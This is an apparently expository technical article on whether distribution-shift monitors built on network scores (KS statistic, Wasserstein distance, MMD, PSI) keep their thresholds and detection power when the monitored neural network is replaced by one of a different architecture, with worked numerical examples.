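# Portability of distribution-shift monitors across neural network architectures

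## What does a shift monitor measure, and what would make it portable?

Distribution shift is a change in a neural network's inputs, either between training and use or during use. For example, a hospital might replace its X-ray machine, or a chatbot might gain users who write in a second language. A distribution-shift monitor is a program that runs alongside the network and compares its recent outputs with outputs from a period the operators consider normal. It raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a set threshold.

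Operators also replace networks, sometimes with one of a different architecture. An architecture is a network's design, such as ResNet (a convolutional design for images) or the vision transformer, not a particular trained copy. A team that has tuned a monitor to the old network would like to keep the monitor, and whether it can depends on what the monitor measures. The monitor works on scores, the numbers that the network assigns to inputs, such as the probability that an X-ray shows pneumonia. It does not measure the inputs themselves or the network's accuracy.

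### Why monitors watch scores

Operators care about accuracy and would measure it directly if they could. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring*, the documentation of a commercial service, advises customers to compare predictions with the true answers, or labels, whenever they have them, but often they do not. In medicine, labels are frequently late, expensive or missing, according to Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes the same problem for networks that judge whether a text sent to a language model is harmful. When a network predicts events far in the future, there may be no labels at all, as *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points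 out.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a detector that raises an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, drops more than 5% below its starting level. The detector fired shortly after the decline began when labels were available instantly, but when labels were delayed by months to years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never fired before the simulation ended.

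Scores, by contrast, come with every prediction and need no labels, but they are still a proxy. In the same simulation, label-free tests on the most predictive input features also found no shift, so monitoring without labels can miss a decline entirely.

### One monitor from start to finish

Leong's monitor is simple enough to follow through every step. It watches one number per prompt, the probability of "unsafe".

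Before monitoring begins, the network scores a reference set of 100 or 200 harmless prompts. The monitor sorts these scores and stores them as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), a curve that gives, for every value between 0 and 1, the share of scores at or below it. This reference curve stays fixed, because updating it could hide a gradual shift. As traffic arrives, a sliding window holds the most recent 100 or 200 scores. After each input, the monitor computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between the window's CDF and the reference CDF. It is 0 when the curves coincide and 1 when one set of scores lies entirely below the other.

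Some gap always appears by chance, so the monitor needs a threshold. Leong ran it on 50 null streams (harmless prompts with no shift), recorded the largest KS statistic in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 maxima. A KS statistic above the threshold raises an alarm, except during the first two windows' worth of inputs. To test the monitor, Leong fed in 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, and counted how many shifted prompts it took to raise an alarm.

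Microsoft's service runs much the same steps on a schedule. The customer chooses the distance and sets the threshold. The available distances include the KS statistic and a normalized Wasserstein distance, which for single scores depends on the area between the two curves. The documentation recommends making these choices with data scientists who know the model, which suggests that Microsoft doesn't expect one threshold to suit every network.

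Unlike detectors that judge one input at a time, this kind of monitor judges a window of inputs together. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) distinguishes the two and focuses on the information that a group of inputs carries as a group. If pneumonia becomes fifty times as common, each X-ray may look ordinary even though the proportions have changed. Conversely, one bizarre image in a window of 100 can move the window's CDF by at most 0.01. Evidence that a single-input detector works well on many architectures is therefore weak evidence about a window monitor.

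Four quantities describe how well a monitor does its job:

- The false-alarm rate is the share of unshifted cases that raise an alarm, and it matters whether a case is a window or a whole stream. Eight separate windows with a 5% rate each give a 34% chance of at least one false alarm over the stream, if the windows are independent. Leong's threshold aims at streams, about 3 in 100.
- Detection power is the chance that a given shift raises an alarm when the false-alarm rate is fixed.
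- Latency is the number of inputs between the start of the shift and the alarm.
- AUROC is the chance that a shifted case gets a higher detector value than an unshifted one. It involves no threshold. If every normal window scores 0.3 and every shifted one 0.5, the AUROC is perfect, and a monitor with its threshold at 0.2 still alarms all day long.

### The inputs reach the monitor only through the network

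An image classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns its raw outputs into one probability per class. A monitor can track the top probability alone or all of them. A classifier that predicts a single yes-or-no outcome produces one risk score, as in Leong's case. A monitor can also track the embedding, the vector in the network's last hidden layer, often using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel-based distance between two sets of vectors.

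All of these are products of the network, so the same change in the inputs changes the scores differently on each network. Suppose a camera lens fogs up and 30% of images come out blurred. Network A gives each sharp image a top probability of 0.95 and each blurred one 0.60, so the KS statistic between foggy and normal traffic is 0.30. Network B, which was also trained on blurred images, gives both kinds 0.95, so its statistic is 0, even though both monitors are working correctly.

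Latency follows from the same arithmetic. Call the KS statistic of the full shift *D*, the window size *w* and the threshold *τ*. After *n* inputs from the new conditions, a share *n*/*w* of the window has changed, so the expected gap is about *Dn*/*w*, and it reaches the threshold at

$$n \approx \frac{w\,\tau}{D}.$$

With a window of 100 and a threshold of 0.25, network A's monitor alarms after about 83 inputs. Network B's never does, except by accident. (This ignores sampling noise, which in a window of 100 is considerable.)

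*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) introduced the approach as black-box shift detection. In its example, a pneumonia classifier trained in August labels about 0.1% of patients positive for months, then 5% in January. Since the network is the same, the change must come from its inputs. If the inputs to any fixed network keep their distribution, so do its outputs. An output difference too large to be chance is therefore evidence that the input distribution has changed, whatever the architecture.

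The distribution of inputs can change without changing the distribution of a network's outputs. A network groups inputs by the output values they produce, and a monitor that tracks outputs measures only the share of inputs in each group. It misses changes within a group that leave these shares the same. A new network groups inputs differently, so the monitor may miss different changes.

Label shift is a favourable special case, in which the mix of classes changes but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. Lipton and colleagues proved that the distribution of predicted classes then changes if and only if the mix of true classes does. The proof requires that every class in the new data also occurs in the old, and that the network has an invertible confusion matrix (the table of predicted against true classes). A network that cannot distinguish two classes at all fails the second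 condition. This is a strong portability result because it applies to any network with an invertible confusion matrix, but it covers only label shift and does not establish how many inputs a monitor needs to detect the change.

The method's reputation outside label shift owes much to *Failing Loudly* by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). They simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation, missing classes and adversarial perturbation, on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). They compared ways of condensing the images before testing for a shift, using between 10 and 10,000 test images, five random splits of the data and a significance level of 0.05.

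The best method overall ran a separate KS test on each softmax probability and applied the Bonferroni correction, which with ten classes means raising an alarm only if some test gives a p-value below 0.005. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The same KS tests on raw pixels detected 36%, 54% and 72%. MMD on the same softmax outputs detected only 50% with 1,000 images. These rates are averages, and results varied widely between shifts. With 10,000 images, the KS tests on softmax outputs detected the strongest image distortions every time and the faintest noise 10% of the time.

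The method performed well, but these results provide little evidence about portability because every softmax output in the comparison came from one architecture, ResNet-18.

### Four things that may or may not carry over

A team that swaps networks has little outside guidance on monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that practitioners complained of a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods. The question of whether a monitor still works should also be split into parts, because the procedure, the numerical threshold, the detection power and what an alarm implies about accuracy can each fail while the others remain valid.

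The procedure is the most robust part of a monitor. Scoring a reference set, freezing it and comparing windows with it works on almost any network that outputs numbers. It breaks if the replacement network returns only a label, "safe" or "unsafe", because a KS test on a continuous score can't be run on labels. The team would need another test, and probably more data. Rabanser and colleagues used a chi-squared test on the counts of predicted classes, and at 1,000 images it detected 46% of shifts, compared with the 70% above. Even when the procedure carries over, the new network has to score the reference set again, or the monitor will measure the difference between the two networks and report it as a shift. This mistake is usually easy to notice with embeddings, because the vectors often differ in length (768 numbers in two of Leong's networks, 3,584 and 4,096 in the other two), but with probabilities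 it doesn't cause an error.

If a replacement network were identical to the old one except that it reported risk from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, every Wasserstein distance would be 100 times larger, and the old threshold would trigger an alarm on practically any window. Multiplying the threshold by 100 would make the monitor exactly as good as before. Real networks differ in more complicated ways, but the failure is of the same type, in that the distances still contain the information needed to detect shift and only the threshold is wrong.

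Loss of detection power is worse, because no choice of threshold can recover information that the scores do not contain. Lipton and colleagues trained a small two-layer network on MNIST, simulated a shift by removing a share of one digit's images from the source data, and ran a KS test on the outputs. When they removed 80%, the test had much lower power on a network trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) than on the same network after five. The significance level and architecture were the same in both cases, so when later comparisons find that two networks differ in detection power, the cause may not be their architecture.

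A monitor of scores tests only for a change in the data, which may not reduce accuracy. Dolin and colleagues treat a change in the data and a loss of performance as separate hypotheses with separate tests, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses "harmful" only for shifts that degrade performance excessively. Rabanser and colleagues encountered a harmless shift in COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects on a turntable, when they used one half of the rotation as reference and the other half as new data. Their tests correctly flagged the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer.

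A shift that leaves one network's accuracy intact might well reduce another's. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), networks of three architectures all lost accuracy on images from datasets other than the one they were trained on, and the size of the loss varied with both the architecture and the dataset. Monitors on three networks could therefore all raise an alarm at the same time, each with a well-set threshold, even though the right response might be to retrain one network and leave another alone.

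## How do the KS statistic and the Wasserstein distance respond to a change of network?

Rescaling a network's scores changes the Wasserstein distance, so every threshold set on the old scale becomes invalid, but it doesn't change the KS statistic. This makes the KS statistic the better choice for a monitor that must keep working after its network is replaced, but only if the new network ranks inputs in the same order as the old one. There is no reason to expect that of a network with a different architecture.

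### A height and an area

Let *F* be the CDF of the reference scores and *G* the CDF of the scores in the window. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, a survey of ten ways to compare distributions, define the two distances as

$$\mathrm{KS} = \sup_x |F(x)-G(x)|, \qquad W_1 = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F(x)-G(x)|\,dx.$$

The KS statistic is thus a height and W1 an area. ("Sup" covers the case where the gaps approach a largest value without reaching it.)

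The same area can be added up sideways:

$$W_1 = \int_0^1 |F^{-1}(t)-G^{-1}(t)|\,dt,$$

where $F^{-1}(t)$ is the score that a share *t* of the reference set lies at or below. For two samples of equal size, this means sorting both, pairing lowest with lowest and so on up, and averaging the differences within the pairs. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, accordingly describe the Wasserstein distance as a measure of "horizontal" discrepancies. It grows with how far scores have moved. The KS statistic depends on what share of them has crossed some point, and the distance they travelled makes no difference.

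The units differ too. The KS statistic is a share, so it always lies between 0 and 1. W1 is in the units of the score and can be as large as the range of the scores.

### Stretching the scores

Let *φ* be any strictly increasing function, so that a larger score always becomes a larger score and no two scores merge. A score is at or below *x* exactly when its transformed value is at or below *φ*(*x*). Writing $F_\varphi$ and $G_\varphi$ for the CDFs of the transformed scores, we get

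$$F_\varphi(\varphi(x)) = F(x), \qquad G_\varphi(\varphi(x)) = G(x).$$

If a change of network rescales the scores but preserves their order, the vertical gaps between the two cumulative curves move sideways but keep their heights, so the largest gap, which is the KS statistic, stays the same. With samples, the curves change only at observed scores, so only the gaps at those scores need checking. The KS statistic also stays the same if one network reports the probability of "safe" and the other reports the probability of "unsafe", provided each network also scores the reference set.

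For W1 the sideways movement matters. If *φ* is smooth, with slope *φ*′, substitution in the integral gives

$$W_1^{\text{new}} = \int |F(x)-G(x)|\,\varphi'(x)\,dx.$$

W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, so multiplying all scores by *c* multiplies W1 by *c*. A curved transformation *φ* enlarges this area where *φ* is steep and shrinks it where *φ* is flat.

Suppose two networks, A and B (not the pair in the foggy-lens example), score the same four reference inputs and the same four shifted inputs. Each score is a logit, the raw output before a sigmoid or softmax turns it into a probability. Network A gives the reference inputs scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the shifted inputs scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Network B gives each input twice the score that A does.

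On A, the shifted curve lies 0.25 above the reference curve from 0 to 4, so the KS statistic is 0.25 and W1 is 0.25 × 4 = 1. On B, the gap is still 0.25 but runs from 0 to 8, so the KS statistic is unchanged and W1 is 2. A W1 threshold of 1.5 would raise an alarm on B but not on A for the same eight inputs.

The natural fix is to divide W1 by a quantity that scales with the scores, such as the standard deviation of the reference scores. This standard deviation is 1.118 on A and 2.236 on B, so the normalised distance is 0.894 on both. Normalised distances are common in practice. Microsoft's service offers one, and *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) uses one with a threshold of 5%, but warns that the threshold must change if the normalisation method does.

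Unfortunately the repair only works for straight-line changes. Suppose the monitor tracks probabilities, so that each logit *x* first goes through the sigmoid 1/(1+*e*^(−*x*)):

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| KS, logits | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| W1, logits | 1 | 2 |
| W1 ÷ reference standard deviation, logits | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| KS, probabilities | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| W1, probabilities | 0.121 | 0.125 |
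| W1 ÷ reference standard deviation, probabilities | 1.24 | 2.54 |

The sigmoid flattens out at high logits, so it squeezes B's reference scores together near 1. Their standard deviation is 0.049, against 0.097 on A, and dividing by it makes the same shift look twice as large on B. Here the team would have done better to leave W1 alone, since the raw distances on probabilities nearly agree. But that is luck. Add 1 to all of A's logits and 2 to all of B's, and the raw distances become 0.066 and 0.030. (Replacing scores by ranks would give W1 the same invariance as the KS statistic.)

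Ramdas and colleagues show that, when scores are continuous and samples are large, the invariance also applies to how the KS statistic varies by chance when there is no shift. They also show that the corresponding variation of the Wasserstein distance depends on the distribution of the scores.

### Networks that order inputs differently

The proof requires the new scores to be an increasing function of the old ones. Network C breaks this condition. It gives the same scores as A, except that the reference input that got 1 now gets 3, and the shifted input that got 3 now gets 1. The reference scores are now 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the shifted scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2. At a score of 1, the shifted curve is at 0.75 and the reference curve is still at 0, so the KS statistic is 0.75, three times its value on A. W1 is 2.

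This affects latency. By the formula *n* ≈ *wτ*/*D*, a monitor with a window of 100 and a threshold of 0.2 raises an alarm after about 80 shifted inputs on A and 27 on C.

If a monitor flags every input that scores at or below a cut-off (or above it, if shifted inputs score higher), the KS statistic is the largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the share of shifted inputs flagged and the share of normal inputs flagged. The best cut-off flags a quarter of the shifted inputs on A and three quarters on C, with no normal inputs flagged on either. The KS statistic therefore measures how well the network's score separates this particular shift from normal traffic. That separation depends on what the network learned in training, so it can change with a new network.

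Even a change much smaller than a new architecture can reorder inputs. Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a constant *T* before the softmax, usually to bring its probabilities closer to its actual accuracy. It never changes the predicted class, and so, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) points out, it leaves accuracy untouched. With two classes it also leaves the order of inputs untouched, because the top probability is 1/(1+*e*^(−Δ/*T*)), where Δ is the difference between the two logits, and this rises with Δ at every temperature. With more classes the top probability is

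$$s_T = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j r_j^{1/T}}, \qquad r_j = e^{z_j - z_{\text{top}}},$$

where the sum runs over all classes but the top one. Now the result depends on how the other classes share what is left.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with three classes. One input has logits −2, −3 and −3, so one class is clearly ahead of the other two. Another has logits 0, −0.1 and −3, so two classes nearly tie and the third is far behind. Raising the temperature from *T* = 1 to *T* = 3 reverses the order of their top probabilities, which fall from 0.576 to 0.411 for the first input and from 0.512 to 0.428 for the second.

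Changing the temperature *T* can change the KS statistic even though the network's predictions stay the same. In a four-class example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), three images, P, Q and R, have top probabilities of 0.450, 0.400 and 0.380 at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.3 these become 0.594, 0.771 and 0.575, which puts Q first. At *T* = 3 they become 0.328, 0.296 and 0.299, which puts Q last. Suppose that normal traffic is half P and half R, and that a shift replaces all of it with Q. At *T* = 1, Q is between the other two and the KS statistic is 0.5. At the other two temperatures, Q is either above both or below both, and the KS statistic is 1.

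How often this happens on real data is less clear. A change of temperature can reverse the order of any two inputs that tie at a temperature in between, and such pairs needn't be rare. For example, a pair that ties at *T* = 2 has one order at *T* = 1 and may well have the other at *T* = 3. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* argues that only a vanishingly small subset of inputs can swap places, because two inputs tie only at isolated temperatures. But that reason shows only that an exact tie at any given temperature is rare.

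Some evidence also goes against the optimistic reading. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) examined 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling usually improved the AUROC for separating correct predictions from wrong ones by confidence. This AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so where it improved, scaling must have changed the order of some inputs. Some architectures also ranked their own errors better than others, with a subset of vision transformers doing better than EfficientNet-V2, a convolutional design. The paper didn't measure KS statistics, so the size of the effect on a monitor remains open.

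A sigmoid is strictly increasing in exact arithmetic, but rounding can give different logits the same probability. In 16-bit half precision, every logit above about 8.3 becomes a probability of exactly 1. If a very confident network gives reference logits of 11, 12, 13 and 14 and shifted logits of 10, 11, 12 and 13, the KS statistic on the logits is 0.25, as on A. On the probabilities it is 0, because all eight round to 1. Such ties can only lower the KS statistic, since merging scores removes points at which the two curves might have differed. A monitor on saturated probabilities may therefore have less power to detect a shift than the same monitor on logits.

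### Shifts that no distance can detect

When a network gives shifted inputs the same scores as normal ones, as with the foggy lens, *F* and *G* are the same curve. The KS statistic, W1 and every other distance between the two sets of scores are then 0. Transforming the scores first doesn't help, because applying the same function to identical distributions gives identical distributions. The team would need to monitor something else, such as the embedding, since the last layer can turn different embeddings into the same score.

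Whether this is bad depends on what the network does with the inputs. *Distribution Shift*, from the documentation of DataEval, a software library for checking datasets, discusses monitors of a classifier's uncertainty. If a change of lighting alters pixels but leaves the classifier as sure as before, the distance is close to 0 and the monitor raises no alarm, which the documentation counts as an advantage. The monitor also misses a shift that the classifier confidently gets wrong, because the distance is again close to 0.

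### How far KS and W1 can disagree

Two inequalities limit how much the KS statistic and the Wasserstein distance can differ, but they are loose. A team that switches from one distance to the other when it changes networks can therefore use them only as a rough guide for converting its old threshold into a new one.

When all scores lie between 0 and 1, the area between the curves can't exceed its greatest height times its width:

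$$W_1 = \int_0^1 |F(x)-G(x)|\,dx \le \mathrm{KS}.$$

If the scores span a range of length *L*, W1 is at most *L* × KS. On network A this bound is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which equals W1 because the gap between the two cumulative distribution functions is the same across the whole range.

In the other direction we need an assumption, since a curve could have a tall gap over a very narrow interval. Suppose that the reference scores have a density of at most *C*, so that *F* never rises faster than *C* per unit of score. Let the gap be *D* at some point, with *F* below *G*. Moving right, *G* can't fall and *F* climbs at a rate of at most *C*, so the gap takes at least a distance *D*/*C* to close. The area between the curves therefore contains a triangle of height *D* and base *D*/*C*. (If *F* is above *G*, the same argument works moving left.) So

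$$W_1 \ge \frac{D^2}{2C}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \mathrm{KS} \le \sqrt{2\,C\,W_1}.$$

Ross (2011) proves the same bound in *Fundamentals of Stein's method* by replacing the step at a cut-off with a ramp and choosing the ramp width that gives the tightest bound.

If the reference scores spread evenly over 0 to 1, then *C* = 1, and a W1 of 0.02 guarantees a KS statistic of at most 0.2. If a confident network's scores cluster near 1 and their density peaks at 50, the same W1 gives a bound of 1.41, which is uninformative because the KS statistic never exceeds 1. Gaunt and Li (2022), in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*, call the inequality typically sub-optimal. They also extend it to densities that grow without limit near some point, as the density of very confident scores may do near 1. If the density grows there like (1−*x*)^(−*a*),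 with *a* between 0 and 1, their bound on the KS statistic shrinks with W1 to the power (1−*a*)/(2−*a*). At *a* = 0.5 this is a cube root instead of a square root, so a small W1 gives a weaker guarantee.

A simple example shows the same looseness. Suppose a network gives every normal input a top probability of 0.99. One shift makes 2% of inputs drop to 0.01 (on a task with thousands of classes, say), and another makes 20% of inputs drop to 0.98. The KS statistic is 0.02 for the first shift and 0.2 for the second, while W1 is about 0.02 for the first and 0.002 for the second. The second shift is therefore ten times as large as the first by the KS statistic, but only about a tenth as large by W1. A team that swaps one distance for the other changes which shifts its monitor reacts to.

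The KS statistic does worst on rare inputs. Where both cumulative curves lie below 0.02, the gap between them can't exceed 0.02, even if scores in that region have become twenty times as common. DataEval therefore recommends the KS test for shifts in the bulk of a distribution and the Anderson–Darling test, which gives the tails more weight, for rare events. If a new network moves the affected inputs from the middle of its score distribution to the edge, a KS monitor that was sufficient before may have to be supplemented with a test that is more sensitive to the tails.

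Some monitors use W2, a higher-order Wasserstein distance based on the squared distances that scores move, which gives long moves more weight. Like W1, it depends on the scale of the scores. For scores between 0 and 1, a relation in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) implies that W2 squared is at most W1.

### MMD and binned measures

Embeddings have many coordinates, so there is no single cumulative distribution curve to compare. The Wasserstein distance has a version for vectors, but Ramdas and colleagues note that with *d* coordinates (three or more), the error of its estimate from *n* inputs shrinks only as *n*^(−1/*d*). Halving the error then takes 2^*d* times as many inputs, which is infeasible for an embedding of 768 numbers.

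Hence the popularity of MMD. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. With the usual Gaussian kernel, $k(a,b)=e^{-\|a-b\|^2/\gamma^2}$, the similarity is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, over a distance set by the width *γ*. Let $S_{\text{ref}}$ be the average similarity between pairs of reference vectors, $S_{\text{cur}}$ the average between pairs of current ones, and $S_{\text{mix}}$ the average between a reference vector and a current one. Then

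$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = S_{\text{ref}} + S_{\text{cur}} - 2\,S_{\text{mix}}.$$

The logits of networks A and B can be treated as one-dimensional vectors. Most terms in the MMD estimate then cancel, leaving MMD² = (1 − *e*^(−16/*γ*²))/8 on A. With *γ* = 4, the estimate is 0.079 on A and 0.123 on B, so a threshold of 0.1 would raise an alarm only on B. Doubling *γ* for B brings its estimate down to exactly A's value. With *γ* = 1, both networks give 0.125 because the kernel is so narrow that even neighbouring logits count as largely dissimilar. With *γ* = 40, B's estimate is about four times A's. How well an MMD threshold carries over between networks therefore depends on the kernel width *γ*, which is unrelated to the shift.

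A change in embedding length causes the same trouble. If each coordinate varies about as much as before, the squared distance between two typical vectors grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. Two of Leong's networks have embeddings of 768 and 4,096 coordinates, a difference that multiplies the squared distance by 5.3. A kernel width that gave typical pairs a similarity of 0.37 in the smaller embedding would give them 0.005 in the larger one. Nearly all vectors would then look dissimilar whether or not the data had shifted, so the kernel width has to change with the network.

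Even a well-chosen width may not be enough. Dolin and colleagues caution that tests can lose power in high dimensions, whereas Ramdas and colleagues point out that the error in estimating MMD² doesn't depend on the dimension. Both can be right, because as the dimension grows, the error may stay the same while a given shift produces a smaller MMD².

Binned measures sort scores into intervals and compare the share of scores in each. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes one of them, the population stability index (PSI), as widely used in industry. With $p_i$ and $q_i$ as the reference and current shares in bin *i*,

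$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with the average of the two, which keeps it finite when a bin is empty. PSI becomes infinite in that case, unless the software adds a small amount to every bin.

The portability of Jensen–Shannon divergence and PSI depends on how the bin edges are set. If the edges follow the quantiles of each network's own reference scores, any two networks that order inputs alike put the same inputs in the same bins, so each measure takes the same value on both networks, as the KS statistic does. Edges fixed at 0.1, 0.2 and so on do not guarantee this agreement. With them, the probabilities from A and B give Jensen–Shannon divergences of 0.108 and 0.099 (using natural logarithms), and PSI is infinite on both, because only a shifted input falls in the bin that starts at 0.5. The difference between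 the divergences is small, but fixed bins can also miss a shift completely. If a network's scores all lie above 0.9, they all fall in the top bin, and a drop from 0.99 to 0.92 leaves both measures at 0.

### Does twice the distance mean twice the shift?

Thresholds are easier to adjust if the distance grows steadily with the amount of change. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, found that their KS distance did not. They trained a network to control the traffic lights at a simulated intersection, using vehicle counts from Orem, Utah. They described an hour of traffic by the share of vehicles in each of eight phases, which are groups of movements that get a green light together, and then altered these shares step by step. At a KS distance of 0.02, the traffic already differed from the training hour by 12%, measured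 as the sum of the absolute differences in the eight shares. When the distance was six times as large, at 0.12, this sum had only doubled.

Tonguz and Taschin's formula isn't the usual KS statistic, because it takes the largest difference in any one phase's share instead of the largest gap between cumulative curves. The shares must sum to 1, so if one phase gains 0.12, the others must lose 0.12 between them, and the total difference is at least 0.24. A largest difference of 0.02 allows any total from 0.04 to 0.16. The reported 12% is near the top of that range, while the doubled figure, about 24%, is at the minimum for a largest difference of 0.12. The first step seems to have changed most phases a little, and the later ones seem to have mainly changed a single phase. If so, the unevenness comes largely from how the researchers built their scenarios. Still, it illustrates a weakness of any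 distance based on the largest difference, including the true KS statistic: the same value can go with very different amounts of change elsewhere.

Performance, however, worsened fairly steadily as the distance grew. Each increase of 0.02 lengthened travel times by 42% on average and cut the share of vehicles that got through by 3.7%. Tonguz and Taschin suggest that a transport department could stop using the network at a distance of 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles. The relationship was less consistent in the real traffic data. Two afternoon hours had almost the same distance, 0.067 and 0.069, but average travel times of 315 and 635 seconds, though the number of vehicles also differed.

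Their monitor also differs from the others here in that it computes distances from traffic counts, so changing the neural network at the same intersection would not change the distances. The limit of 0.04 might still be wrong for the new network, because it is based on how one network performed on unfamiliar traffic at one intersection.

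## Why does a threshold set on one network misfire on another?

A threshold has to be above the distances that arise by chance. The distribution of these chance distances is the null distribution, and the value they exceed with a chosen probability, such as 5%, is the critical value. A threshold keeps its false-alarm rate on a new network if the null distribution stays the same. The null distribution of the KS statistic stays the same when scores are independent and have no ties, but dependence or ties can change it. For most other distances, the null distribution changes between networks.

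### The case where the threshold carries over

The KS statistic depends only on the order of the reference and window scores when we sort them together. For example, two reference inputs (R) and two window inputs (W) can fall in six orders. The statistic is 1 for RRWW and WWRR, and 0.5 for the other four. If there is no shift, chance alone determines which of the four inputs are in the window, so all six orders are equally likely and the statistic is 1 with probability 1/3. This probability is the same on every network, however it ranks the four inputs, as long as no two scores tie.

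The same argument works for larger samples. With *m* reference inputs and *n* window inputs, the critical value is approximately

$$c(\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{m+n}{mn}}, \qquad c(\alpha)=\sqrt{-\tfrac12\ln\frac{\alpha}{2}},$$

where *α* is the false-alarm rate for one window. At 5%, *c* is 1.358, so two samples of 100 have a critical value of 0.192 and two samples of 200 have one of 0.136. The formula contains nothing about the network.

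Ramdas and colleagues show that, for large samples, the scaled gap between the two cumulative curves behaves like a Brownian bridge, a random curve that starts and ends at zero. The distribution of the scores stretches parts of this curve sideways and squeezes others, but doesn't change its maximum height.

Two networks give the same KS statistic for a real shift only if they rank inputs alike, but their false-alarm rates match even if they don't. A team could replace its network with a completely different one, score the reference set again, keep the threshold of 0.192, and still get a false alarm on 5% of normal windows. The monitor may detect real shifts more or less often, though. Software that takes a p-value as its cutoff also keeps the false-alarm rate the same across networks, because it calculates the critical value from the sample sizes.

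### Wasserstein distances depend on the shape of the scores

W1 has no universal critical value. At any score *x*, the share of *n* inputs that score at or below *x* varies by chance around its true value *F*(*x*), with a variance of *F*(*x*)(1−*F*(*x*))/*n*. The average size of an error can't exceed its standard deviation. Adding up over all scores gives the bound in *Nonparametric Inference Based on Expected Order Statistics* (2026) on the average distance between a sample, with cumulative curve *F*ₙ, and the distribution it comes from:

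$$\mathbb{E}\,W_1(F_n,F) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\int\sqrt{F(x)(1-F(x))}\,dx.$$

When a window is compared with a reference set, the same argument applies with √(1/*m* + 1/*n*) in place of 1/√*n*. In large samples the errors are roughly normal, so the true average is about 80% of the bound.

The integral is a property of the network's scores. It is large when scores spread out and small when they bunch together. For two unshifted samples of 100, four simple score distributions give these averages:

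| Scores on normal traffic | Average W1 by chance | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.044 | 0.153 |
| Evenly spread from 0.9 to 1 | 0.0044 | 0.153 |
| 90% at 0.99, 10% at 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.113 |
| Bunched just below 1, with an exponential tail (average 0.98) | 0.0035 | 0.177 |

With a threshold of 0.03, a monitor on the first network would raise an alarm on most normal windows. On the second, it would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would also miss any shift that lowered all scores by 0.02, a fifth of their range. This can happen even if the team tuned the threshold carefully on some other network.

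Dividing by the standard deviation of the reference scores removes most of the difference between networks. The averages in the last column still vary, but the critical values vary less. W1 is never smaller than the difference between the two sample means, and the largest distances that arise by chance consist mostly of that difference. Once we divide by the standard deviation, the difference in means has the same spread on every network.

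Normalising by the reference set's standard deviation works least well on very confident networks. Suppose a network gives 99% of normal inputs scores very close to 0.99 and the other 1% a score of 0.01. A reference set of 100 normal inputs will contain no low scores in 37% of cases. The standard deviation is then tiny, so the first low score from a normal input to enter the window produces a very large normalised distance.

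A fixed normalised threshold also doesn't account for window size. A monitor with a threshold of 0.05 would raise an alarm on almost every normal window of 100 from the first network in the table, but the same threshold might be sensible for windows of many thousands. Changing the window size is therefore a reason to recalculate the threshold, just as changing the network is.

Because the threshold depends on the score distribution, it can't be looked up in a printed table. *Multivariate goodness-of-Fit tests based on Wasserstein distance* (2020), which tests whether a sample comes from a fully specified distribution, computes a separate critical value for each distribution. It draws many samples of the right size from the distribution, measures the distance for each, and takes the critical value from the quantile of those distances. For a monitor, the specified distribution is that of the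 network's own scores on normal traffic, so the simulation has to be repeated for each new network.

### Tied scores make the KS test too cautious

The argument about equally likely orders relies on no two scores being tied. Ties, such as those from rounding, shrink the gaps that arise by chance, so the standard threshold is too high.

Suppose a network gives 90% of normal inputs a score of 1 and the other 10% a score of 0. The KS statistic is then the difference between the two samples' shares of zeros. With 100 inputs in each sample, that difference has a standard deviation of 0.042. The textbook threshold of 0.192 is more than four standard deviations from zero, so the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 instead of the intended 5%.

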